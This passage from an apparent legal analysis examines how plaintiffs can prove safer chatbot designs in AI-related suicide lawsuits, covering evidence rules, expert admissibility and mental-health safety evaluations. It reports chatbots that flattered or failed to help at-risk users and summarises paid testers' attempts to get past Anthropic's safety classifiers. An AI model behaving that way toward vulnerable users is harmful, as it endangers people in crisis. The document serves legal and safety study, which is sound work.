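The developer has three further arguments against using a later version as the alternative design. First, a model released in October 2025 was not available in April, so the plaintiff's expert would have to show that OpenAI could have done the same work sooner. That seems easier to show for routing, which mainly needs a classifier and a second model, than for training that drew on so many clinicians. Second, the developer could say that the improvement came from a bundle of measures, so nobody can tell how much the training or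 the routing contributed. Third, it could point to side effects. On a test of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% for the August model to 44% for the October model, and the rate of wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%, though these differences are small and may be due to chance.

A still later change comes closer to the example case, in which the crucial message mentions no plan. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation and adding "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to the next. When ChatGPT detects a danger, it can decline the harmful part of a request and help with the rest. OpenAI reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, and that users in its tests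 had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries. The announcement doesn't give the underlying rates, and a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. An expert would need those rates because a system that responds safely 90% of the time fails a quarter as often as one that does so 60% of the time.

### Whether a jury may hear about a later fix

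In federal court, *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* limits how a plaintiff can use a fix that the developer made after the injury. If the fix would have made the injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use it to prove negligence, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning. The usual justification is that companies might otherwise delay repairs for fear of creating evidence against themselves.

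The rule allows the judge to admit the later measure for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness or, if the other side disputes it, proving that a precaution was feasible. A developer can therefore keep its October update from the jury by conceding that it could have built the same thing in April. The concession settles feasibility, but the plaintiff must still prove that the alternative was reasonable and would have prevented the harm. If the developer's witnesses insist that no such safeguard was possible, the plaintiff can use the update to contradict them. Even then, the judge may exclude the evidence if the danger of prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value, according to the committee notes in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010).

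Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury. OpenAI's April 2025 rollback came after Adam Raine's death and before Alice Carrier's, so the rule could apply to it in a claim over his death but not in one over hers. An expert can still propose the same safeguard independently, as long as nobody tells the jury that the developer later adopted it.

California's courts follow a different rule. Section 1151, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*, excludes evidence of later measures only when it is offered to prove "negligence or culpable conduct". The leading case on how this applies to strict liability is the Supreme Court of California's *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974). The plaintiff was a passenger in a Scout off-road vehicle that fell 500 feet into a canyon. He blamed its aluminium-alloy gear box, which the manufacturer argued had broken on impact. Three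 years after the accident, the manufacturer switched to malleable iron. The trial judge let the jury hear about the switch, and the jury awarded the plaintiff $700,000.

The court upheld the verdict. It reasoned that section 1151 did not apply because a strict liability plaintiff does not have to prove negligence or culpable conduct. It also thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a dangerous product unchanged, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one piece of evidence from a jury. Justice Clark dissented, observing that carmakers change hundreds of things in each new model for many reasons, and that jurors who hear about only one of these changes may take it as an admission.

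Both arguments apply to chatbots. OpenAI announced new safeguards within weeks of the Raines' suit in a California court, where *Ault* had been the law for half a century. That fits the majority's view of how large companies behave. But AI developers also update their models constantly, often for reasons of cost or style, so Clark's warning about reading too much into a change applies to them at least as well as to carmakers.

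*Ault* is now a minority position, so the choice of court matters. In the coordinated San Francisco cases, the jury could consider the October 2025 update on the strict liability claim, though the judge might tell jurors to ignore it when deciding negligence. In a federal suit over similar facts, such as *Lyons*, Rule 407 would generally bar the plaintiff from using the update to prove a defect. This makes it much easier for a plaintiff in state court to prove that a safer design was possible.

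### A rival's safeguard

A rival's product can show that a safeguard works outside a laboratory. For a plaintiff suing OpenAI, the best-documented example is probably a set of classifiers built by Anthropic and described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a language model to generate example exchanges from a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content, then trained two classifiers on those exchanges. One classifier reads the user's message, and the other reads the chatbot's reply as the model produces it and can stop the reply partway.

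Sharma and colleagues tested one version on attempts to get chemical weapons information from the chatbot. The chatbot refused 14% of these attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. The classifiers also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or roughly one extra refusal in every 260 requests, and increased the computing needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that flagged fewer requests and needed less computing. A probe, which is a very small classifier that uses the numbers the chatbot's own model computes as it writes, checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger, separate classifier. In a month-long test on real traffic that did not affect users, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. It needed about 3.5% as much computing as the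 previous generation of classifiers. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past it and found one serious weakness, a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation.

A plaintiff's expert could use these results to show that a company can screen every exchange on a popular chatbot at a modest cost. Anthropic published the first system in January 2025, three months before Adam Raine died, but it didn't publish the cheaper one until January 2026, so the fair comparison for a conversation in 2025 is with the earlier system and its higher costs.

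The defence would point out that these classifiers detect help with weapons. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous no matter who asks. But a user who writes that everyone would be better off without them may be in danger, may have had a bad day or may be a novelist trying out dialogue. The classifier in the example case would have to tell these users apart. Anthropic's work is therefore good evidence that a developer could have installed such a classifier, but weak evidence of how many crises it would catch or how many harmless conversations it would interrupt.

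### A component that already exists

Sometimes the missing safeguard is one the developer already had or could have gotten from another company. The Raines allege that OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that scores text and images for harmful content, was scoring everything their son sent. OpenAI also offers this service to other companies, so a plaintiff suing the maker of a small companion app could argue that the app should have used it.

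The Raines say that OpenAI had the scores but did not use them to trigger any action. They say the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. They propose that ChatGPT end such conversations automatically, as they say it already does when a user asks for copyrighted material. The comparison is loose because, in the example they quote, ChatGPT declines to supply the text of a book, which is an ordinary refusal and need not end the chat.

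The safeguard's effect depends on the score at which it ends a conversation. At 90%, it could have acted on at most 23 of those messages. At 50%, it could have acted on 181, but it would presumably also have cut off many more users who were in no danger. The last photograph Adam sent, which showed his preparations, scored 0%, so no threshold would have caught it. The parents' case for this safeguard therefore depends on the earlier messages, and on whether stopping those conversations would have changed what happened later.

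Both families also complain that no human stepped in. Carrier alleges that Alice expressed suicidal thoughts about 41 times in 18 months and that OpenAI never alerted her family or a crisis service. With human escalation, the system passes a flagged conversation to a trained reviewer, who can contact a relative or the emergency services. An expert could show that OpenAI already had a way to send messages to reviewers. OpenAI could respond by pointing to the number of conversations that would need review. It estimates that 0.15% of its users, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Reviewers would have to read those conversations and decide when to override a user's privacy. The Raines' request that OpenAI notify parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts would involve fewer people, but OpenAI would first have to know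 which users are minors and who their parents are.

### A design that nobody has built

An expert may also propose a new design, but the snowboard helmet case in the previous section shows the danger of being vague. "Train the model to be safer" is about as useful to a court as proposing a helmet with a harder shell and a softer liner. For the crisis classifier, a useful proposal would specify the training examples, the threshold, how much of the conversation the classifier reads, the fixed response and what happens if the user keeps typing. A working prototype is the best answer to the objection that the design is only a theory.

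How much an expert can do without the developer's help depends on the type of safeguard. A text classifier needs only text, so an outsider can build one and run it on the log. A probe like Anthropic's needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI do not give to customers. For changes to training, an outsider's best substitute for the developer's model is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

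| Safeguard | What an outsider can do | What needs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Different rewards, trained refusals or safer partial answers | Try the method on an open-weight model | Retrain the original model with its own data and rewards |
| Text classifier with a fixed response | Build it and run it on the log | Count false alarms on real traffic |
| Probe inside the model | Build one for an open-weight model | Build one for the original model |
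| Routing to another model | Imitate it with models on sale today | Run the original models and routing software |
| Ending a chat or limiting its length | Work out from the log when the rule would have applied | Try the rule on real users |
| Age check | Test a commercial service on volunteers | Estimate ages from account histories |
| Human escalation | Ask clinicians what they would have done with the log | Measure staffing, delays and success in reaching families |

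The developer would say that an outsider's prototype has never been tested with millions of users, and that an expert who knows how a conversation ended can easily design a measure that would have caught it. An expert can reduce the hindsight problem by finalizing the design before reading the conversation log. The lack of testing at scale is harder for an outsider to fix. An expert who retrains an open-weight model to flatter people less can show that the method can work, but the developer's original model may respond differently. The plaintiff would then need to obtain that model through discovery, or get a court order requiring the developer to run the experiment. This puts plaintiffs at a serious disadvantage in claims about training, because the developer has both the means to test the alternative and the most to lose from the result.

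### When nobody knows how to make the model safe

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that ordinary liability rules may fail for the most dangerous AI systems. Researchers don't yet know how to make an advanced model behave reliably as its developer intends. If such a model causes great damage, the people it injures may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented it, and the developer could escape liability because the problem was so hard. Weil proposes holding developers strictly liable for certain harms from advanced AI, as the law does for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, so that plaintiffs wouldn't have to prove a better design. The Connecticut court had a similar worry about novel products when it refused to make plaintiffs prove a reasonable alternative.

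One reply is that restricting deployment is itself a design choice. A developer that cannot make a model safe for children can offer it only to adults. If it cannot stop an AI agent from misusing a bank account, it can withhold access to bank accounts or require a person to approve each payment. It can also keep an older model in use until it understands the new one. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it restored the previous version of GPT-4o before it had fully worked out what had gone wrong with the update.

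The effect of a restriction is often easy to prove. An agent without access to a bank account cannot empty it, and no expert has to predict what a retrained model would have written. But a restriction also takes the feature away from users who would have used it safely. The broader the restriction, the more the proposal looks like a different product, or like a claim that the developer should not have released the model at all, which American courts have been unwilling to accept.

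The reply therefore only partly answers Weil's objection. It works well when the danger comes from one feature or affects one group of users, but badly when the same general ability makes a model both useful and dangerous. For example, a model that can find weaknesses in software can help people repair them or exploit them. A developer could limit that ability to vetted customers, and a court could treat this as an alternative design. But if a vetted customer causes the harm, or the model causes it while doing what a vetted customer asked, the plaintiff again has no alternative except keeping the model off the market.

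## What judges require before an expert may testify

A plaintiff who has found an alternative design still needs an expert to explain it to a jury. The developer will usually try to have that expert's testimony excluded, and if it succeeds, the case may end before any juror hears about the alternative.

### From the expert's report to the judge's ruling

In federal court, the expert first writes a report that sets out every opinion, the reasons for it and the data behind it. The other side's lawyers question the expert under oath and then file a motion to exclude some or all of the testimony. In *St. Laurent v. Metso*, a District of New Hampshire case about a rock-crushing machine, the machine's maker argued that the report left out data the expert had considered and that the opinions did not satisfy Rule 702. The judge may hear the experts without the jury present before deciding which opinions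 to allow.

In the example case, the user's expert would have to hand over the classifier, its training examples and its test results. The developer's lawyers would want to know whether the expert read the log before choosing the threshold, and how many other thresholds the expert tried.

If a judge excludes a plaintiff's evidence of an alternative design, the plaintiff may not get to replace it. In a hernia mesh case in Massachusetts, a federal judge excluded the plaintiff's opinions on alternative designs, and the plaintiff then offered a new expert affidavit with a different design. Yeary, who blogs about such cases from the defence side, reports that in June 2026 the judge postponed deciding the design claim until a ruling on whether the plaintiff could use the affidavit.

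Blaming the maker for missing evidence may not work either. In *Norman v. Grove*, the plaintiff told the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, that he had no expert evidence on a safer design because the maker had not produced the documents he asked for, but he lost. A plaintiff who needs a developer's old model or internal tests should press for them during discovery, since an appeal is probably too late.

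### What Rule 702 requires

Under Rule 702, an expert may qualify through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party offering the expert must also persuade the judge that, more likely than not:

1. the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury;
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. it comes from reliable principles and methods; and
4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

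*Daubert* concerned a claim that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable and relevant, and suggested several factors to consider. Judge Jones (1997), in *Watkins v. Telsmith, Inc*, lists them:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so;
- whether other specialists have reviewed it and a journal has published it;
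- how often it gives a wrong answer;
- whether there are standards for using it; and
- whether the field generally accepts it.

These factors are a guide, and a judge can give some of them little weight. An expert on the crisis classifier could do well on the testing factor, because anyone can run a classifier on a set of conversations and count its mistakes. The next section discusses how far such counts can be trusted. Standards and general acceptance are harder to show in a field this young.

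In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court added that a judge may examine whether an expert's data support the conclusion. An electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals in the equipment he had worked on, and his experts relied partly on studies in which researchers injected infant mice with massive doses of those chemicals. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' opinions because there was "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. The same objection could apply to an expert who retrains a small open-weight model to flatter people less and then concludes that the developer's much larger model would have answered one user differently.

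In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court held that judges must screen engineers as well as scientists. A minivan had crashed after a tyre blew out. The plaintiffs' expert based his conclusions only on a visual inspection of the tyre and his experience in the industry, according to Judge Irenas in *Milanowicz v. Raymond Corp* (2001). The Court wanted experts to bring the same "intellectual rigor" to the courtroom as to their ordinary work. A software engineer who would never release an untested classifier therefore cannot expect a judge to accept testimony that relies on one.

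Since December 2023, Rule 702 has expressly required the party offering an expert to persuade the judge that each condition is more likely than not satisfied. Judge Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been treating the conditions as points for the jury to weigh. A judge who doubts that an expert has enough data can no longer admit the opinion and leave that question to the jury. Once the judge finds the basis sufficient, though, the other side must still challenge any remaining weaknesses before the jury. The change makes some older rulings in favour of plaintiffs less secure.

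### California's version

Judges in the coordinated San Francisco cases will apply California's rules instead. The leading case is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), in which a small dental implant company sued a university over a botched clinical trial. The company had made a profit of about $101,000 in 1998. Its expert compared it with the largest firms in the industry and estimated its lost profits at $200 million to more than $1 billion. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge had properly excluded this testimony.

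Under *Sargon*, the judge must exclude an opinion if it rests on material that an expert could not reasonably rely on, if that material does not support the expert's reasons, or if the opinion is speculative. The judge should not choose between two reasonable expert views. This standard is close to *Joiner*'s. A bad comparison is as much a problem in an AI case as it was in *Sargon*, a dental case. For example, an expert who used the results of Anthropic's weapons classifiers to predict how a crisis classifier would perform would be comparing two quite different tasks.

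Under *People v. Kelly* (1976), California also requires new scientific techniques to be generally accepted among scientists in the field. A developer might argue that this rule covers a new way of simulating conversations with a chatbot.

California's risk-utility test shifts the burden of proof to the developer once the user has proved causation. The developer therefore needs experts too, and their testimony must be reliable under *Sargon*.

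### Why judges exclude untested designs

In *Watkins*, a wire rope snapped in 1989 and a gravel conveyor built in 1943 fell on Eugene Watkins, who died the next day. His widow's expert, a civil engineer, proposed five alternative designs, including a second rope and posts to hold up the conveyor if a rope failed. He reached his opinion after one day's work, tested none of the designs, did not keep his sketches and calculations, and never asked to examine the rope. The trial judge excluded his testimony and entered judgment for the conveyor's maker, and the Fifth Circuit affirmed.

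The widow argued that *Daubert* should not apply to an expert who used only experience and ordinary engineering principles. Jones replied that exempting such experts would reward them for having less factual support. The Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in *Kumho Tire*, two years after *Watkins*.

*Watkins* also shows the risk of the bargain over later safety measures described in the previous section. The widow's lawyer agreed not to mention later conveyor designs because he believed the maker had conceded that the alternatives were feasible. But the maker had conceded only that the technology existed in 1943. It still disputed that the conveyor would have been as useful with the alternative designs, and the widow had no admissible evidence on that point. A plaintiff who gives up evidence of a chatbot's later safeguards should get the developer to state exactly what it concedes,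 including whether the safeguard would have worked without annoying or misleading other users.

Jones relied on *Cummins v. Lyle Industries* (1996), a decision of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. Grace Cummins had lost three fingers in a trim press. Her expert had not tested his alternative designs or read any studies of such tests, and he lacked practical knowledge of how the proposed parts would work in a factory. The court said that testing is not always essential, but that an expert has to consider whether the new part is compatible with the rest of the machine, how efficient the two designs are, and what the alternative would cost to install and maintain. It thought most of these questions could not be answered reliably without tests.

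Several forklift rulings suggest that an expert's work on an alternative design matters more than the idea itself. In *Dhillon v. Crown*, two experts said that a forklift should have had a rear door. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2001) reports that the Seventh Circuit noted that neither had designed a model with one, or tested whether it would be affordable and at least as safe. But in *Congilaro et al v. Crown Equipment Corporation et al*, a federal judge in New York let a jury hear much the same proposal against the same manufacturer, noting that the experts' theory about the door had been tested. Mealey's *Magistrate Judge Finds Alternative Design Ideas Speculative, Bars Testimony* (2025) reports that a Texas judge barred experts in another forklift case because their alternatives were only "speculative concepts". Judges can also be too strict, and Mealey's *Panel* reports that the Seventh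 Circuit ordered a new trial in a forklift case because the trial judge had wrongly excluded an expert on alternative design.

### What can take the place of a prototype

In *Milanowicz*, Irenas reviewed rulings from around the country and listed nine things that can make an engineering opinion reliable. An expert does not need all nine. The right-hand column below lists what each could mean for the crisis classifier.

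| What courts have looked for | A possible equivalent for the crisis classifier |
|---|---|
| Federal design or performance standards | Any federal rule on how chatbots must respond to a crisis |
| Standards from independent bodies | General standards on managing and testing AI risks |
| Relevant literature | Published research on detecting suicidal messages |
| Industry practice | Named rival chatbots that used such a classifier at the time |
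| Design and accident history | Earlier versions of the chatbot and reports of similar conversations |
| Charts and diagrams | A diagram showing how a message leads to a score and a response |
| Scientific testing | Results on conversations that the expert did not use for training |
| Feasibility | The delay and computing cost when the classifier runs with the chatbot |
| Risk and utility | The false alarm rate and the effect of the fixed response on users in no danger |

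Michael Milanowicz lost a finger while adjusting the forks of a lift truck by hand. His expert said the truck should have had a powered device to move the forks, and that such devices were widely available in 1991. When the maker's lawyer asked him to name one model or manufacturer from that year, he could not, and said he had not thought it necessary to go into the details. He had made no drawings or calculations and had tested neither design. Judge Irenas excluded the testimony and ruled for the maker. An expert in an AI case who says that "other companies had crisis classifiers" without naming a product and a date would make the same mistake.

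Other experts have testified without building anything. In a case about a ladder, an expert calculated that thicker legs and a longer gusset, a type of brace, would have prevented the plaintiff's fall. The Illinois State Bar Association reports that the lack of live tests did not matter because the opinion rested on "centuries-old" mathematics that the defence's expert accepted. AI experts can seldom rely on calculation alone, because there is no accepted formula for predicting how a retrained chatbot will answer a message, so they usually have to run an experiment.

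Evidence that the maker considered a similar design can also help get an expert's testimony admitted. Oliviah Constable was thrown from a BMW when its door opened as the car rolled over. The car unlocked its doors automatically when the front airbags inflated. BMW argued that her expert could not propose a different unlocking system without having designed one. According to Products Liability Law Reporter's *Engineering expert's testimony admissible in BMW crash unlock system defect suit* (2023), the judge disagreed, citing the expert's almost 50 years of experience and evidence that BMW had considered a system with a different delay. An AI developer's design documents could support an outside expert in the same way.

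The judge in the District of Arizona's *In re Bard IVC Filters Products Liability Litigation* (2019) was even more lenient. The case concerned small metal filters that doctors place in a large vein to catch blood clots. Robert McMeeking, an engineering professor, proposed extra anchors and other features. He had not tested them, but many were already on rival filters. The judge let him testify and said that the lack of testing affected only the weight of his opinion. Both this ruling and the BMW ruling came before the December 2023 amendment. A judge could still reach the same results, because the rival filters and BMW's own plans gave the opinions some support. But the judge would first have to find that support sufficient.

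### Safer in general or safer in this case

An expert may have good evidence that an alternative is safer overall but be unable to say that it would have prevented a particular injury. In an earlier ruling in the same litigation, *In re Bard IVC Filters Products Liability Litigation* (D. Ariz. 2018), the judge let McMeeking testify that an older Bard filter was safer than the newer ones. McMeeking could not say that it would have been safer for any particular patient, and the plaintiffs accepted this limit.

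The plaintiffs in *Zaremba v. General Motors Corporation* failed because they had evidence only of a general improvement. A drunk driver lost control of a Pontiac Trans Am at nearly 100 miles an hour and rolled it. The driver died and a passenger suffered severe brain damage. The plaintiffs' engineer said that two roof rails and stronger glass would have kept the driver and passenger inside the car, but he offered no drawing, model, test or calculation. The plaintiffs pointed to General Motors' own tests, in which a similar roof had made an earlier model stiffer. Judge Cabranes (2004) answered that a stiffer car would not necessarily keep its roof panels and windows in this crash. A doctor had planned to testify that the safer car would have reduced the injuries, but his opinion depended on the engineer's, so it failed too.

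The same thing could happen in the example case. A psychiatrist might testify that the user would have called for help after seeing the fixed response, but that testimony would lose its basis if the judge excluded the opinion that the classifier would have flagged the message.

A case can sometimes continue after a judge excludes an expert's opinion about a particular accident. In the Second Circuit's *Colwell v. Sig Sauer, Inc* (2026), a police sergeant's pistol had fired into his leg while, he said, it was in its holster. Two experts proposed a thumb-operated safety switch and a trigger with a small tab in the middle that a finger has to press before the trigger can move. The maker had not challenged their opinions that the pistol's design was defective, and the trial judge did not exclude them. The judge did exclude their opinions that either device would have prevented this accident.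 The experts had not inspected the holster and did not know what had moved the trigger.

The appeals court upheld that exclusion but revived the case. It reasoned that jurors could use the remaining expert testimony, handle the holster and both kinds of trigger, and decide for themselves whether the tab would have helped. It rejected that reasoning for the thumb switch, which works only if the user turns it on, because nobody had shown that the sergeant would have. Judge Sullivan dissented, arguing that jurors could not answer the question reliably from everyday experience.

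Sullivan's objection would be stronger in a chatbot case, because jurors cannot tell from a log how a classifier would have scored a message, whereas they can feel the difference between two triggers. The user's expert would have to run the classifier on the log and report the result. Like the thumb switch, the helpline number in the fixed response helps only if the user acts on it.

These rulings suggest that an expert needs a specific design and evidence as specific as the opinion. Experience and rival products can support a claim that an alternative was possible, and tests can support a claim that it reduces a certain kind of failure. A claim about one event usually needs evidence from that event. But trial judges have a lot of discretion, and the Second Circuit said it was not declaring the pistol experts' opinions inadmissible as a matter of law. Another judge might reasonably have let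 the jury hear them.

### Four opinions about the crisis classifier

Suppose four experts offer to testify in a federal version of the example case.

| Basis of the opinion | What the judge would probably allow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty years of experience in building software | Background on how chatbots and classifiers work | Nothing shows how well this classifier would work |
| Published evaluations of similar classifiers | An opinion that such a classifier was feasible and catches many dangerous messages | The evaluations may use different messages, models or thresholds |
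| A working classifier, tested on comparable conversations and then run on the log | An opinion on how often it works, and that it would have flagged this message | It cannot show what the user would have done next |
| The developer's internal experiments with a similar safeguard | An opinion that the safeguard reduced harmful replies in those experiments | The experiments may not match the version or the kind of conversation at issue |

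The expert with the working classifier is in the strongest position if the test conversations resemble the real one. A classifier that does well on messages that mention suicide openly may do much worse on a message saying everyone would be better off without the writer. The defence would try to show that the expert had chosen easy examples.

*Zaremba* shows why a developer's internal experiments may not be enough, even though they look like the best evidence because the developer can hardly call its own methods unreliable. A finding that a classifier halved harmful replies in short conversations would not show that it would have worked after three hours. The expert also has to do more than repeat the developer's conclusions. In the 2018 filter ruling, the judge did not let McMeeking pass on another expert's view of what Bard had told regulators, because McMeeking had done nothing to check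 it. An AI expert should get the underlying data and analyse it independently.

### Who counts as an expert on AI design

An expert's knowledge must match the opinion, though Rule 702 does not require a particular degree and nobody needs a licence to build a language model. The trial judge in *Watkins* thought a civil engineer was the wrong person to redesign a machine, but the appeals court did not decide that point. In *Zaremba*, Judge Cabranes doubted that the engineer was qualified at all, because he had only a bachelor's degree and his practical design work was limited to airbag parts.

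A computer scientist who has trained classifiers could probably explain how the proposed one works and how often it makes mistakes. The developer might object that someone who has only done academic research does not know how to run a safeguard for millions of users, much as the expert in *Cummins* did not know how the parts would work in a factory. An engineer who had worked on safety at another AI company could better answer that objection.

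But that engineer could not tell the jury whether the user was close to suicide, or how people in that state respond to a helpline number. The user would need a clinician for that, and perhaps a statistician to analyse the false alarms. None of these experts could easily testify about motive. The 2019 filter ruling barred McMeeking from saying that Bard "made a choice" to leave out certain features, because he had no basis for saying the company had considered them. An AI expert may explain what a developer's documents show about a safeguard, but should leave the lawyers to argue that the company put growth before safety.

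Judges who want help with the technology can consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center publishes with the National Academies. The fourth edition, released at the end of 2025, includes guides to engineering and computer science and a new one on AI. The manual does not bind judges. It can help a judge understand what training and testing involve, but the judge still has to decide whether a particular expert did them well enough.

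### When the evidence itself comes from an AI system

Experts on AI will often use AI in their work. For example, an expert might have one language model write a thousand test conversations and another grade the replies. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) presents the law professor Jeffrey Bellin's view that the existing rules already cover this use of AI, because experts must show that any AI tools they rely on are reliable. Bellin sees a gap in the rules when a non-expert witness reports what an AI system concluded.

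Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same statement from a person would count as expert testimony. The federal advisory committee on evidence voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft for comment, with the Justice Department opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May 2026 the committee decided not to move ahead yet and revised the draft so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain the AI system. It also planned to consult technology specialists at its next meeting, scheduled for October according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

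Even if adopted, the rule would not affect most of the evidence in a chatbot case. The user in the example case offers the log to show what the chatbot wrote, not as an expert opinion that the chatbot was right. It is less clear whether the rule would cover scores from a moderation system. A score of 90% for self-harm is a fact about the developer's software if the plaintiff uses it to show that the software had flagged a message, but it looks much more like an expert's diagnosis if the plaintiff uses it to prove that the writer was in real danger.

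Under the committee's draft note, judges should also usually reject the output of an AI system that nobody can explain. But according to Furman's report, a party may overcome this problem by having an expert describe the system's training and show, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The note has no legal force, but if a judge followed its reasoning, the user's expert would not have to explain why the classifier gave the crucial message a high score, as long as tests on similar messages showed that the classifier was rarely wrong.

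## Whether AI evaluations are reliable enough to be evidence

An expert who proposes a crisis classifier has to tell the court how often it works. The figure will nearly always come from an evaluation, a structured test of how an AI system behaves. Researchers have published many evaluations of chatbots in mental health conversations since 2025, some with tens of thousands of replies, so an expert will rarely lack numbers but will have more trouble finding ones that support the particular claim in the case.

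### How an evaluation is made

An evaluator chooses test conversations, collects the chatbot's replies, scores them and turns the scores into a rate. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots this way in conversations with simulated teenagers. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, each with a profile of the teenager, an opening message and facts to reveal later. The researchers expanded these into 983 versions by varying details such as whether the teenager accepts or refuses an offer of help. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, and another model scored the conversations against 22 safety criteria.

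Each chatbot went through the scenarios with and without a prompt stating that the user was aged 13 to 17 and telling the chatbot to put safety first. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria without the prompt and 24.9% with it. This is close to what a plaintiff's expert needs, because it compares the same chatbots with and without a guardrail.

Those percentages depend heavily on how the researchers counted. They counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. The rates were lower for single conversations. When the teenager accepted an offer of help, chatbots failed 19.9% of the time without the prompt and 12.7% with it. From the same study, one lawyer could tell a jury that the prompt cut the failure rate by 18 percentage points, and another could say 7.

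### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

A test has construct validity if its score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles on language model benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and warns that a weak link between the questions and that quality leads to poorly supported claims.

An expert who measures "suicide safety" by checking whether a chatbot's first reply to a suicidal message recommends outside help would miss what the chatbot does after the user refuses that help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which 99.7% of first replies recommended outside help. The simulated user then refused it up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after the first refusal,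 while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. In all five available comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner.

The first-reply test would make these designs look equally safe, but persistence isn't obviously a better measure. Nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be, and the Claude models kept asking whether the user was safe even though they rarely repeated the recommendation.

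Tests can also miss a chatbot's failure to recognize indirect signs of danger. *TherapyProbe* (2026) reports that three chatbots passed direct crisis tests but failed when simulated users hinted at suicidal thoughts over several messages. In the *SAFE-Teen* tests, the prompt cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but chatbots still missed indirect suicide risk 52% of the time. The user's expert would therefore need test messages that only hint at danger, like the crucial message in the example case.

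### Who scores the replies

Most large evaluations use a language model to grade conversations, because people take too long to read thousands of them. Researchers often measure how well a grader agrees with people using kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a comparison in which a keyword search scored 0.049 against human labels, a panel of three models scored 0.432 and a single small model scored 0.567. Two people scored 0.835 against each other.

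An overall agreement rate can hide serious errors when failures are rare. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes tests of whether an AI agent's stored memories lead it to behave unsafely. The grader and a human annotator agreed on 90.6% of 855 cases. But the grader reported 161 violations caused by memory, and the annotator confirmed only 81 of them.

A grader's errors do not always help the side that uses it. Let s be the share of harmful replies that the grader catches and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly marks as harmful. If these are the same for both designs, then

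measured difference = (s − f) × true difference

Suppose the true rates of harmful replies are 20% and 5%, and the grader has s = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The measured rates will be 26% and 14%, so the difference shrinks from 15 points to 12, which would help the developer. The errors would help the plaintiff instead if the grader missed a larger share of the alternative's harmful replies. This could easily happen with the crisis classifier, because its fixed response always contains a helpline number. A grader that checks for one will always pass the response, however badly it fits the conversation.

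Human experts are not a reliable standard either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies using the same instructions. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and interviews suggested that they held different but coherent views of good care. In a lawsuit, each side could hire a psychiatrist whose approach suits its case.

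Models agree with human raters much more on narrow questions. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared a panel of models with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa was 0.97 on whether the reply failed to refer the user to help, but 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's beliefs. An expert can therefore get reliable scores by asking narrow questions, but those questions may leave out the harm at issue in the lawsuit.

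### Short tests and months of use

Most studies send a chatbot one scripted message and score one reply, according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, but Adam Raine and Alice Carrier talked to ChatGPT for months. Longer tests have had less favorable results. The company Mpathic tested leading chatbots with 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 clinicians. The chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the danger was subtle or developed slowly, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

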